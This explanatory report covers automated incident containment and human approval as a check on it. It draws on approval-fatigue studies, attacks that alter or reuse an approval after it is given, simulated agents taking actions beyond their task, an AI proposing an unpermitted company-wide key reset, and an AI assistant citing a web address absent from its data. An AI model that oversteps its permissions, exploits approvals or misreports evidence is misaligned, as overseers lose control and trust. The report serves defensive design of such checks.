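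The software confirms from the login service's records that the token belongs to server 7 and that nothing else has used it in 90 days. The only job that depends on the server is a product release at 04:00, and a simulation shows that the other 11 servers can finish it on time. The actions and targets are on the approved list, and the software hasn't isolated anything in the past hour. By 02:11 it has revoked the token, isolated server 7 for an hour and blocked the address that was receiving the data. Because server 7 is already isolated, the block is meant to cut off any other machine that the intruder controls through that address.

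The software then checks that its actions worked. The login service rejects the old token, a test machine can't connect to server 7, and server 8 completes a small trial build. The software doesn't issue a new token, because nobody has cleaned server 7 yet. It schedules a page for 02:51, so an engineer has 20 minutes to extend the isolation before it ends.

At 02:24 and 02:31 the agents on servers 3 and 9 report programs reading tokens there as well. Because of the earlier theft from server 7, the software rates these alarms highly and isolates both servers. At 02:38 the agent on server 11 raises the same alarm. A fourth isolation within the hour would exceed the cap, so the program that holds the console's credential rejects the command and pages the on-call engineer.

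The intruder may be spreading through the build servers, or the detector may be reacting to a nightly maintenance script that reads every server's token. If the script is the cause, the cap has stopped the software from taking all 12 servers offline and preventing the release, but if the intruder is spreading, server 11 stays connected until the engineer responds. Token revocations have a separate cap, so the software can reduce that risk by revoking server 11's token.

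The page should include what the engineer needs to decide. Bilal and colleagues list the proposed change, the conditions it requires, the checks already completed, a staged rollout plan, how to undo the change and links to the evidence. In Podala Narasimha's design, an approval applies to one exact command and expires, so permission to isolate server 11 wouldn't cover server 12. Even with these measures, an engineer who has just woken up may still judge the case poorly.

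At 02:44 the AI investigating server 7 finds a settings file containing keys for several internal services, and proposes resetting every service key in the company. No row in the matrix permits this, and the software's account can't do it, so the proposal also goes to the engineer. Some of the keys in the file probably need replacing, because the intruder may have copied it. But a company-wide reset would also break programs whose keys were never in the file. The engineer could disable only the keys in the file, or restrict their use to the company's own network addresses until morning.

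If the maintenance script turns out to have caused the alarms on servers 3 and 9, the software has wrongly isolated two servers in one night. That meets the trigger in the matrix row, so the software loses its permission to isolate build servers until the head of platform engineering has reviewed it.

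## Whether human approval works as a check

Waking an engineer at 02:38 to decide about a fourth build server makes sense only if the engineer adds something the software lacks, such as knowledge of the business, a second judgement of the evidence, or accountability for the decision.

### Knowledge of the business

Two researchers spent 14 months working as analysts in a university's security operations centre, where they built an AI assistant. It searched the logs and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action, but it couldn't change any system. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets. The analysts reused its text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in 67%. In 34 tickets they deleted the action it recommended, and they never added one it hadn't proposed.

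Local knowledge explains many of the changes. The assistant labeled 40 alarms uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Such tunnels might be alarming at a bank, but university students set them up all the time. A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 security practitioners, had a similar problem with a language model that kept flagging nightly backups as data theft.

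Nobody rechecked the university's tickets, so some of the 34 deletions may have been mistakes. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant. Still, the analysts clearly had information that the assistant lacked.

Much of this knowledge could go into the software's rules instead. For example, an organisation can record when its backups run. Exempting every student tunnel is riskier because an intruder could use one too, whereas an analyst can check each one. Human approval helps most when the relevant fact is too new or too unusual for anyone to have recorded.

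### A second judgement

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the best experiment on security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the AI tool in the trial. The 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, a control group saw neither, and a third group got the emails in the AI's order of priority but didn't know about the AI. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each set of emails, and told the group that saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

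| The AI's verdict | Analysts wrong when they saw it | Analysts wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

When software wrongly labeled a threat harmless, analysts were much more likely to miss it. In automatic containment, this kind of error may never reach an approver, because the software doesn't send a containment request when it detects no threat.

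The second row most resembles a mistaken request for containment. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, since the difference between 54% and 48% isn't statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one such email, so by a rough calculation the AI's true effect could be anywhere from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 more. Even if the AI had no influence, analysts accepted about half of its false "malicious" verdicts, so they were a weak check because the emails were hard to judge.

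If people approving containment did as well as the analysts who saw the AI's verdicts, they would refuse 46% of wrong requests and 12% of correct ones. The table shows what they would do with 1,000 requests.

| Precision of the software | Wrong actions stopped | Correct actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 96 |
| 99% | 5 | 119 |

At 80% precision, human approval stops about one mistake for each correct action it blocks. At 99%, it blocks about 26 correct actions for each mistake it stops. That could still be worthwhile for a payment system, where a wrong isolation is very expensive, but probably not for a laptop. The analysts in the trial were sorting emails, not approving containment, and they didn't know the company, so real approvers might do better. But they would have to do much better to be useful when the software is nearly always right.

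Seeing the verdicts didn't make analysts careless about time. They spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, against 1.9 in the control group, and slightly less on harmless ones. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match its totals for the 25 emails only if they are minutes.)

In 1983 Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

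Recent results vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples, gave an estimate and then saw an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. The 7% isn't comparable with the 46% in Bono's trial, because it counts all assessments, including those where the AI was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the US military academy at West Point less likely than the general public to follow wrong advice. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found much weaker evidence of deference when experts worked on tasks from their own field. Experiments on the public therefore probably overestimate how often a good analyst would follow wrong advice.

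### Somebody to answer for it

One security chief interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible if a language model's mistake let ransomware through. The chief said customers "want accountability". An approval record identifies who approved an action, but other practitioners in the study said analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI. The person named may therefore not have felt that the decision was theirs.

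Ghanem would count an approver as oversight only if that person has the competence, information and time to judge. By that standard, an exhausted engineer who presses "approve" after 20 seconds is a poor person to hold accountable. It is better to hold the manager who signed the limits in advance accountable, so accountability alone doesn't require a person to approve each action.

### When approval becomes a formality

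Security teams already receive more alarms than they can examine. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, which went ahead even though a security product had raised alerts. If every alarm also produces a request for approval, the approver is overloaded too.

People then stop reading the requests they are asked to approve. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, practitioners rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of using language models in security work. One manager expected analysts to skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip it "again and again" until the model was making decisions without anybody noticing. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with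 AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in one session.

The argument against requiring human approval for every action is that it delays the response but adds little scrutiny. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, letting software act within limits and auditing a sample of its actions afterwards would catch more errors than approving each one. Nobody has tested that prediction directly.

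Those who favour approval reply that people can still judge requests properly when there are few of them. Software can be designed to send fewer requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut approval prompts from its coding tool by 84% by letting it act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Pre-authorised limits on automatic containment reduce requests in much the same way.

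It is less clear whether people judge requests better when they receive fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve all 18 blocked 60% of the excessive actions. In another group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. These participants spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but blocked fewer of the excessive actions (54%).

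A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action and did worst, blocking 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so limits made up mostly of such rules decide very little in advance. The session lasted about 11 minutes, though, which is too short to show how months of requests would affect an approver.

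More evidence supports giving people better information when they approve requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them harmful. Many of the harmful requests looked innocent. In one, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but it has built the report from records the user told it not to share.

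| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, which only rearranged those facts, may have had no effect, because the estimated range of its effect includes zero. The best version took 17 seconds longer than the worst, which is little compared with a 20-minute wait for approval.

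Neither experiment involved security analysts approving containment, but together they suggest that reducing the number of approval requests is unlikely to help much if each request still consists of only a command and two buttons.

An organisation can also check whether its approvals have become a formality. If one request in ten is wrong and somebody has approved 50 in a row, the chance that all 50 were right is about 0.5%. Ghanem recommends comparing how often people overrule the machine with how often it errs, and planting known faults to see whether reviewers catch them. A planted containment request must have no effect if somebody approves it.

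### What the approver should see

The invented company's software could send this request about server 11:

| Part of the request | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | At 02:38 an unknown program read server 11's token. Servers 3, 7 and 9 had similar alarms. *Not checked: whether tonight's maintenance script reads tokens.* |
| Exact action and target | Isolate server 11 for one hour |
| Expected disruption | Eight build servers remain; the 04:00 release may be 30 minutes late |
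| Smaller alternative | Revoke server 11's token and leave the server connected |
| Cost of waiting | An intruder could alter the release. The last three alarms came seven minutes apart |
| Way back | Release the server, then run a trial build; about five minutes |
| If nobody answers by 02:48 | Revoke the token only, and call the second engineer |

The evidence should come from the original source and not only from a model's summary. Analysts at the university put only three tickets through the AI assistant in the first four weeks, because they couldn't trust its written account of what other tools had reported. Use rose sharply after Banstola and colleagues had it attach screenshots of the tools' own pages. The analysts' caution was reasonable, since the assistant once named a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its data. An analyst discovered this only by asking where the address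 had come from.

The line about the maintenance script matters as much as the alarms. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing missing evidence as missing, and taking the action and target from a trusted record rather than the AI agent's own description, which may be wrong. In this case, the engineer can see from the gap that the first step is to check the maintenance schedule.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends colour-coding approval requests by how easily staff can undo the action, and adding a "modify" button beside "approve" and "reject". The "modify" button is particularly useful for containment, because an engineer who thinks an hour is too long can choose 20 minutes instead of refusing and waiting for another proposal. The request should also state the harm that waiting could cause, because refusing has consequences too, which a prompt with two buttons doesn't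 show.

Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. That is awkward at night, when reviewers who are paged already know that the software suspects an intruder. The screen could at least show the evidence before the proposed action.

### Tying approval to one action

Human approval is a weak check if the software can use it for something the person didn't approve. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested attacks made after a simulated person had approved a command, such as changing the command's details or using the same approval twice. When the approval didn't specify the action, four such attacks succeeded every time. Asking the person for a one-time code didn't stop a changed command, because the code doesn't specify which command it authorizes. Tying the approval to the exact command stopped both the changed commands and the reused approvals.

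To tie an approval to one exact command, the program that holds the security console's credential can calculate a fingerprint of the action, the target and the duration. The approval contains that fingerprint and works once. If any of the three details has changed when the command arrives, the fingerprints won't match and the program will refuse the command. The target should be a permanent device identifier, since a network address that belonged to an infected laptop at 02:00 may belong to another machine by 03:00. This does not protect against an approver who misreads the request. In the same tests, an attempt to extend a permission to a new recipient triggered a new request under some designs, and the simulated approver missed the change 20% of the time.

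An approval also needs its own expiry time, separate from that of the isolation it permits. If the engineer approves at 02:40 but a fault delays the command until 05:00, the release may have finished and the alarm may have turned out to be false. For a command that takes one minute, an approval that lasts ten minutes is long enough.

Requiring two people to approve could help with rare and highly disruptive actions. If each wrongly approved 54% of mistaken requests, as in Bono's trial, and they judged independently, both would approve only 29%. But they would also block 23% of correct requests instead of 12%, and the organisation would have to reach two people at night. Their judgements won't be independent if the second person sees that the first has already approved. A second approver also protects against a stolen or misused account, which better judgement by the first person cannot do.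 Stopping the software or releasing a machine by mistake usually does less harm, so one person should be enough to approve those actions in most cases.

### A system with separate records for decisions and results

Huynh, Tang and colleagues built an approval path for school and university networks (*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, 2026). Fixed rules determine each alert's risk level and the response. A high-risk alert can trigger immediate containment if policy allows, a medium-risk alert waits for an administrator, and a low-risk alert goes on a watchlist. A small language model running on the organisation's own computer writes an explanation, but can't change the risk level, the response or its time limit.

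When an administrator approves a block, the system checks that the incident is still open and that the address isn't on a protected list. It checks the list again just before it changes the firewall, in case somebody has added the address since.

The system stores the administrator's decision and the technical result separately, because an approved action can still fail. With a single status, staff could take "approved" to mean that an intruder is blocked when the firewall has rejected the rule, or take "failed" to mean that the administrator refused. Separate records also help with later review, since frequent refusals point to bad alarms and frequent failures point to a faulty firewall connection. If the system crashes partway through an action, it checks for the firewall rule when it restarts. If it can't confirm the rule, it holds the case for a person instead of repeating the command.

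All 96 functional tests, including ten of the approval path, gave the expected result, which shows that the software follows its design. No administrators used it in practice, so the tests don't measure whether people approve the right actions.

The language model added little. Prepared text for each type of alert passed every automatic check in all 30 trials. The model's text passed in only 18 of 30, every answer needed correction, and the analysis took 38 seconds longer. The model was tiny by current standards, and a better one would probably write better explanations. But any model that handles one alert at a time can still delay requests, and eight medium-risk alerts together took more than five minutes. It would be safer to send the administrator the prepared text immediately and add the model's explanation when it is ready.

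### When nobody answers

Many small organisations have only one administrator, so nobody can approve an action while that person is asleep. Delays also happen at staffed centres. Some of the university's tickets stayed open between shifts, one for about five days. A company can improve its chances of a quick response by calling two engineers at once. If each independently answers within ten minutes 70% of the time, at least one will do so 91% of the time. The company can also pay an outside firm to watch at night, but the firm's analysts won't know which server runs the payroll unless somebody has told them.

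The software therefore needs a rule for what to do when nobody responds to a request for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that an agent should pause, which is sensible for an agent sending an email. During an intrusion, however, pausing leaves the intruder connected. One analyst in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* thought delay was riskier than a mistake, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another thought automated action was too risky.

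The table below gives the expected loss from each default for the invented payment system, assuming that blocking remote logins prevents half the loss from a real intruder. It uses the earlier costs of £1.6 million for waiting through the night if there is an intruder, £2 million for isolating the system by mistake and £50,000 for blocking remote logins by mistake.

| Chance of an intruder | Do nothing | Block remote logins | Isolate the system |
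|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £48,000 | £72,500 | £1.94 million |
| 10% | £160,000 | £125,000 | £1.8 million |
| 50% | £800,000 | £425,000 | £1 million |
| 90% | £1.44 million | £725,000 | £200,000 |

The smaller action is best between about 6% and 71%, a range that probably includes most of the cases uncertain enough to need a person's judgment. Doing nothing is best when the alarm is very weak, and isolation is best when it is very strong. For a laptop, where a mistake does far less harm, the software should not request approval at all.

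Attackers can exploit either default for an unanswered approval request. If the software takes no action without a reply, an intruder gains by striking at night or by flooding the approver with requests until the real one gets lost. If the software proceeds without a reply, an attacker can provoke an outage while everyone is asleep.

A company that lets software proceed after ten minutes without a reply has in effect authorised the action in advance and given staff ten minutes to veto it. That can be a good arrangement, but it needs the same limits as any other automatic action. So does a smaller default action, such as blocking remote logins. In either case, the software should keep calling people after it acts, because the smaller action may only have slowed the intruder down.

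## Actions that affect the whole organisation

Blocking remote logins to one payment system leaves most of the organisation working, while disconnecting the whole network cuts off the intruder but also stops nearly everyone's work. Disabling the identity provider, resetting every credential, wiping servers and restoring from backup can be almost as disruptive. Some of the people worst affected may have nothing to do with the organisation's security.

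### Why scale changes the decision

When software isolates a laptop, most of the harm falls on the company that chose to run the software. An organisation-wide action also affects customers, suppliers and sometimes patients. After ransomware disrupted the Scripps Health hospitals in San Diego in May 2021, Dameff and colleagues (2023) found that ambulance arrivals at two neighbouring emergency departments rose by about a third. A hospital that shuts down its own systems to stop an intruder may also send patients to neighbouring hospitals.

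The cost rule for single machines also needs changing, because it assumed that correct containment costs nothing. A full shutdown is expensive even when the intruder is real, because most of the systems it stops are uninfected. If a shutdown costs *S* and has a probability *q* of preventing an attack that would cost *D*, it is worthwhile when *q* is greater than *S* / *D*. If the shutdown costs £50 million and the attack would cost £200 million, *q* has to exceed 25%.

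A detector's 99% confidence that an intruder is present doesn't determine *q*, because the intruder may only want to read email or may already have copied everything of value, or a smaller action may be enough.

Recovery can also depend on the systems that the action disables:

| Action | What recovery may need | How to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the network | The same network, to reach security consoles and internet phones | A separate management connection, and phone numbers on paper |
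| Disable the identity provider | A login through that provider, to switch it back on | An emergency administrator account that doesn't depend on it |
| Reset every credential | Email to deliver the new ones, and staff to check identities | Another way to prove identity, such as in person |
| Wipe servers | Installation files and settings stored on those servers | Copies kept elsewhere |
| Restore from backup | The backup system's own login and index | Separate accounts for the backup system |

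The shipping company Maersk discovered such a dependency in June 2017, when the malware NotPetya wiped its computers. Maersk had backups of many servers but none of its domain controllers, because about 150 of them copied one another and the company expected some to survive. Only one did, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected it before the malware could reach it. Staff used that machine to rebuild the network's logins.

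### Four decisions to shut systems down

Co-op, a British food retailer, widened its containment in steps over a week, as its executives told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On Friday 25 April 2025, intruders impersonated an employee, answered the security questions and had the employee's account reset. They began misusing it about an hour later. Co-op's software restricted the account within minutes and alerted staff, who spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. On Sunday, staff restricted the VPN and other remote access, which left some employees unable to work from home.

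The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to contact a website the attackers used. Co-op's defences blocked the addresses, but the network was making 4,000 web contacts a minute, and a hostile address might have been missing from the block list. Rob Elsey, the chief digital and information officer, therefore paused all communication in that zone of the network. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the group secretary, also attributed the closure to Elsey but dated it to Friday 2 May, so the two may have been describing different steps.

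Co-op's depots went back to manual processes, funeral staff used paper, and the legal business stopped taking new clients. Shops stayed open, and payments and online sales continued because they ran on separate parts of the network. With fewer deliveries, managers had to consider which shops mattered most, including "lifeline" stores in the Highlands and islands where customers have no other shop nearby. A company could give its software a list of those stores, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh a village's food supply against a city shop's sales.

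Co-op (2026) estimates that restricting its systems cost £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit. The estimate probably overstates the cost of the restrictions, since the company would have had to rebuild compromised servers anyway. It also seems to leave out sales lost later because customers had got used to shopping elsewhere.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down all its systems within hours of an attack on 31 August 2025, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star as *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). Factories stopped in Britain, Brazil, China, India and Slovakia. The British plants alone normally make about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, 2025). JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) called the shutdown proactive, but the company has not said publicly who ordered it.

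Much of the harm fell on other businesses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates losses from cyber attacks, put the damage at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) across more than 5,000 organisations (Wells, 2025). JLR set up £500 million of financing so that suppliers could get cash sooner (JLR, 2025), and the government guaranteed a loan of about $2 billion. A supplier with one customer and a month's cash has far more at stake in the shutdown than its size suggests, but it has no part in the decision to shut down.

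Two American organisations made narrower cuts in November 2026. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took some systems offline but left its filing website running. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reports that FinCEN extended deadlines and offered banks a hotline for reports that law enforcement needed. Constantin (2026), in *FinCEN hack*, gives the new deadline as 30 December. An extension is enough for routine paperwork, but banks need the hotline for reports that can't wait a month, such as those about money that is about to leave the country.

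The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance test, disabled new account creation and its CSS Profile, a form that families use to apply for financial aid. It kept the 5 December test on schedule and asked universities to be flexible about aid deadlines (College Board, 2026). *Nonprofit that runs the SAT says some of its student accounts were hacked* (Marcelo and Gecker, 2026) reports that one mother's child had a scholarship application due on 1 December that required the form. Whether the child lost anything depended on the scholarship's administrators, whose response the College Board could influence but not control. Otto links this breach and FinCEN's to ARTEX.

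| Organisation | Who decided | When | What stopped | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-op | Chief digital and information officer, with his team | 1 or 2 May 2025, a week after entry | One network zone; service returned after about 14 days | £107 million in profit |
| JLR | Not public | Within hours of the attack on 31 August 2025 | All global systems; phased restart of production from 8 October | £1.9 billion to the UK economy, for the whole incident |
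| FinCEN | Not public | Announced 24 November 2026 | Some systems | None |
| College Board | Not public | Announced 27 November 2026 | New accounts and the financial aid form | None |

### What the shutdowns may have prevented

Co-op has the strongest case that its shutdown limited the damage. Hostile software was active and the compromise had spread to several of the network's main controllers, but no ransomware ran. Co-op credits the shutdown for this. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of events is at least consistent with it.

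Marks & Spencer (M&S), another British retailer attacked that month, expected to lose £300 million in profit, according to IT Pro's *Co-op chief executive ‘very proud’ of cyber attack response*. If Co-op would otherwise have lost as much, its £107 million shutdown was worthwhile provided it had at least a 36% chance of preventing that loss. The comparison is rough because the two companies differ in size and in what they sell. M&S also took two days to notice its intruders, according to Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025), while Co-op restricted the stolen account within minutes of its misuse. Part of Co-op's advantage may therefore have come from that small, automatic first action.

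The ransomware at JLR could encrypt backup servers as well as live ones. The New York Times investigation, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the case, credits the shutdown with keeping the attackers from taking complete control. The shutdown was early relative to the encryption, but not relative to the intrusion. In June a hacker had published one of JLR's internal network addresses, and the company responded by updating software and rebuilding an old server, but the attackers were already inside and stayed there. IT Pro's *Jaguar Land Rover u-turns on cyber attack containment claims* reports that JLR said on 10 September that some data had been affected, so the shutdown didn't protect everything.

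Nobody has published enough to determine how many of JLR's five lost weeks were due to the shutdown and how many to the damage that prompted it. It is also unclear whether closing part of the network would have been enough. Investigators could reduce both uncertainties by publishing which servers held ransomware that hadn't yet run when the connection went down.

In the two American cases, FinCEN has no evidence that the intruder reached its main databases, and the College Board has no evidence of improper access to its test scores. It is not known whether the shutdowns protected those systems or the intruders never had a route to them.

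### Resetting, wiping and restoring

The College Board also signed users out, reset passwords and began requiring a one-time code at each login. The intruders had been able to start password resets themselves, so a mass reset was safe only if the repair to the reset system worked. Genuine reset emails also make fake ones more believable, and the College Board told users to go to its website rather than trust a message that asked for their old password. It asked test-takers to check before Saturday that they could still sign in. Waiting until after the test would have avoided sign-in problems before it but left the accounts exposed for another week.

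A company-wide credential reset can overwhelm the service desk. If 3,000 of 10,000 employees need help and the desk can check 120 identities an hour, the last employee waits 25 hours. Rushing the checks could let an attacker in, as Co-op's intruders got in by passing an identity check.

In each Windows domain, the password of a special account, krbtgt, protects all login tickets. An intruder who has copied that secret can forge a ticket for anybody, and would keep this access if administrators reset only the employees' passwords. Administrators must change the krbtgt password twice, because Windows also accepts the previous one. Microsoft advises waiting at least ten hours between the two changes, because tickets that employees are still using stop working if the second change comes too soon.

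Wiping a server removes the intruder's programs, along with the evidence and any data that has no backup. Engineers then have to choose which backup to restore. Suppose the intruder entered 14 days before anybody noticed, the median in Mandiant's investigations. Last night's backup probably contains the intruder's tools, while a clean one is missing more than two weeks of orders. Engineers can instead reinstall the programs from original copies and restore only the data, but this takes longer. Co-op kept its network zone closed for about a week while it rebuilt roughly 40 key systems.

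An organisation that wants software to act within seconds doesn't need to let it wipe servers as well. Once the connections are cut, the intruder can't spread through them, and wiping or restoring can usually wait until people have copied the evidence and chosen a backup.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The largest example of the damage one automated change can do was a faulty update, not a containment action. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its endpoint agents a file describing new signs of attack. The file required the agent to examine 21 inputs, but the agent's code supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the agent tried to read the missing one. An error in CrowdStrike's automatic checks had let the file through.

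CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to go to them and delete the file by hand. If a disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key, which some organisations kept on servers that had also crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

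Customers could already delay new versions of the agent itself, but files of this kind went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later adopted staged rollout for these files, so an update now goes to a small group first and reaches the next group only if the first group's machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

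The first group has to be large and varied enough to reveal a fault. This fault hit nearly every machine that loaded the file, so a few dozen machines would have been enough. If a fault affects only one machine in 100, such as an old model of till, a random group of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A group of the IT department's laptops might include none.

Staged rollout works well for new detection rules and routine password changes. It works less well for removing an intruder, because resetting one department's passwords first warns an intruder who holds accounts in another. An organisation can instead test the shutdown or reset command on small groups during quiet months, fix what breaks, and use the tested command everywhere at once in an emergency.

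### Who should hold the authority

The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance who can interrupt critical services, Mboizi reports. To follow this advice, an organisation should name the individual executive and deputies who hold that authority, make sure at least one deputy is always reachable, and specify which systems each person can stop. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens says in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that these people also need the means to act. A deputy who is authorised to disconnect the network but has no login to the firewall still has to reach an engineer first.

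Executives rarely know what depends on a server, so each system's owner should record this before an incident. The record should include which functions must keep running and how long staff can manage without the others. In hospitals and utilities, safety engineers have to do part of this work. Harry Thomas of the industrial security company Frenos told Zurier that the person who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may have to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply.

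A safety engineer at that utility could decide in advance which systems can be disconnected. The office network can be disconnected at any time, since billing can wait. The link between the office and the pumps' control system can be cut if trained operators are on site. The control system stays on until somebody is running the pumps by hand. In a hospital, clinical staff might make a similar list after checking how blood results reach the wards when the network is down. Such a list gives safety engineers an effective veto without anybody having to reach them at night.

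One authorised person should be able to cut a connection in an emergency, but the system owner, the investigators and the executive should all agree before it is restored. Reconnecting too soon could let the intruder back into every system at once, and the urgency has usually passed by then, so there is time to consult them.

European law makes senior management answerable for these arrangements. NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires a company's management body to approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must allow members of that body to be held liable if they breach those duties. At the most important organisations, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban a chief executive who fails to correct serious deficiencies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to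 banks and other financial firms since January 2025, gives the management body ultimate responsibility for managing technology risk.

Neither law requires an executive to order a shutdown personally. DORA requires firms to design networks so that they can sever connections instantly, and it mentions automatic isolation of affected systems as one possible measure. Management can therefore delegate the action to a duty manager or to software, but it stays responsible for that choice. A mistaken shutdown that severely disrupts a service would probably also count as a reportable incident under NIS2, with an early warning due to the authorities within 24 hours. DORA also requires firms that restore backups on their own systems to use systems separate from the originals, which addresses the kind of dependency that nearly ruined Maersk's recovery.

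### When an attack is faster than the executive

The objection to keeping this authority with people is that an attack may destroy everything before anyone answers the phone. NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Wired's 2018 account. No chain of deputies can act that quickly. A company would probably survive a mistaken shutdown of a few hours, but it may not survive losing all its servers and backups.

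Delegating emergency authority shortens the delay to minutes. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, had authorised its control room to stop operations. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that an employee found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021 and alerted a supervisor, who ordered the shutdown. By 6:10 staff had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline. That is fast for people and would be quick enough against the many intruders who need hours. But the supervisor had to decide without knowing whether the ransomware could reach the pipeline's controls. Nobody has shown that it could, and the five-day stoppage led to fuel shortages in several states. Delegation can produce a quick decision, but the person who makes it may know less than an executive would have learned a few hours later.

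Narrower delegation reduces that risk. A duty manager might be allowed to cut the links between parts of the network for two hours if servers in two of those parts start encrypting files, while only the executive can extend the cut or stop production. The manager also needs to be assured that they won't lose their job over a reasonable mistake, or they will call the executive anyway.

Rehearsed partial shutdowns are a stronger reply because they reduce the risk the manager has to take. Co-op could close one zone and keep its tills working because it had divided its network years before it needed to. Its board had also rehearsed this kind of attack. Kendal-Ward told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the most useful part of the preparation was settling how people would make decisions under pressure, because nobody can predict which systems will fail. Co-op had paper procedures too,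 but he said the important thing is how often a company tests them. Elsey thought that relying on pen and paper was no longer sustainable and wanted a separate set of computers for core services.

Some partial shutdowns are small enough to automate. Software could disconnect the backup system at the first sign of encryption. A false alarm might mean losing one night's backup. Even this disconnection may come too late in a 45-second attack, in which case the organisation has to rely on barriers already in place, such as a divided network and a backup that is normally offline. These barriers also work when the detector misses the attack.

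Automating the full shutdown is harder to justify. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 0.5% chance each year of an attack that would cost £300 million and that only an automatic shutdown could stop. Automation would then save £1.5 million a year on average. If a false shutdown costs £5 million, automation is worthwhile only if false shutdowns happen less than about once every three years. The company would need about ten years without a false shutdown to be 95% confident that they are that rare. Trial modes at many similar companies could provide the evidence sooner. Automation would be easier to justify for a company that a single attack could destroy and that can stop for an afternoon without much harm, such as a small design firm. It would remain hard to justify for a hospital, where a false shutdown might kill patients.

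When an intruder holds only a few machines, software can contain the attack through small actions and doesn't need permission for a shutdown. But many small actions can add up to a shutdown that nobody approved. For example, a retailer might have 40 shops that each depend on one local server, and allow the software to isolate one server per site. If a worm, or an update mistaken for an attack, triggers the same alarm in every shop, the software can isolate all 40 servers without exceeding its limit, and every shop will close.

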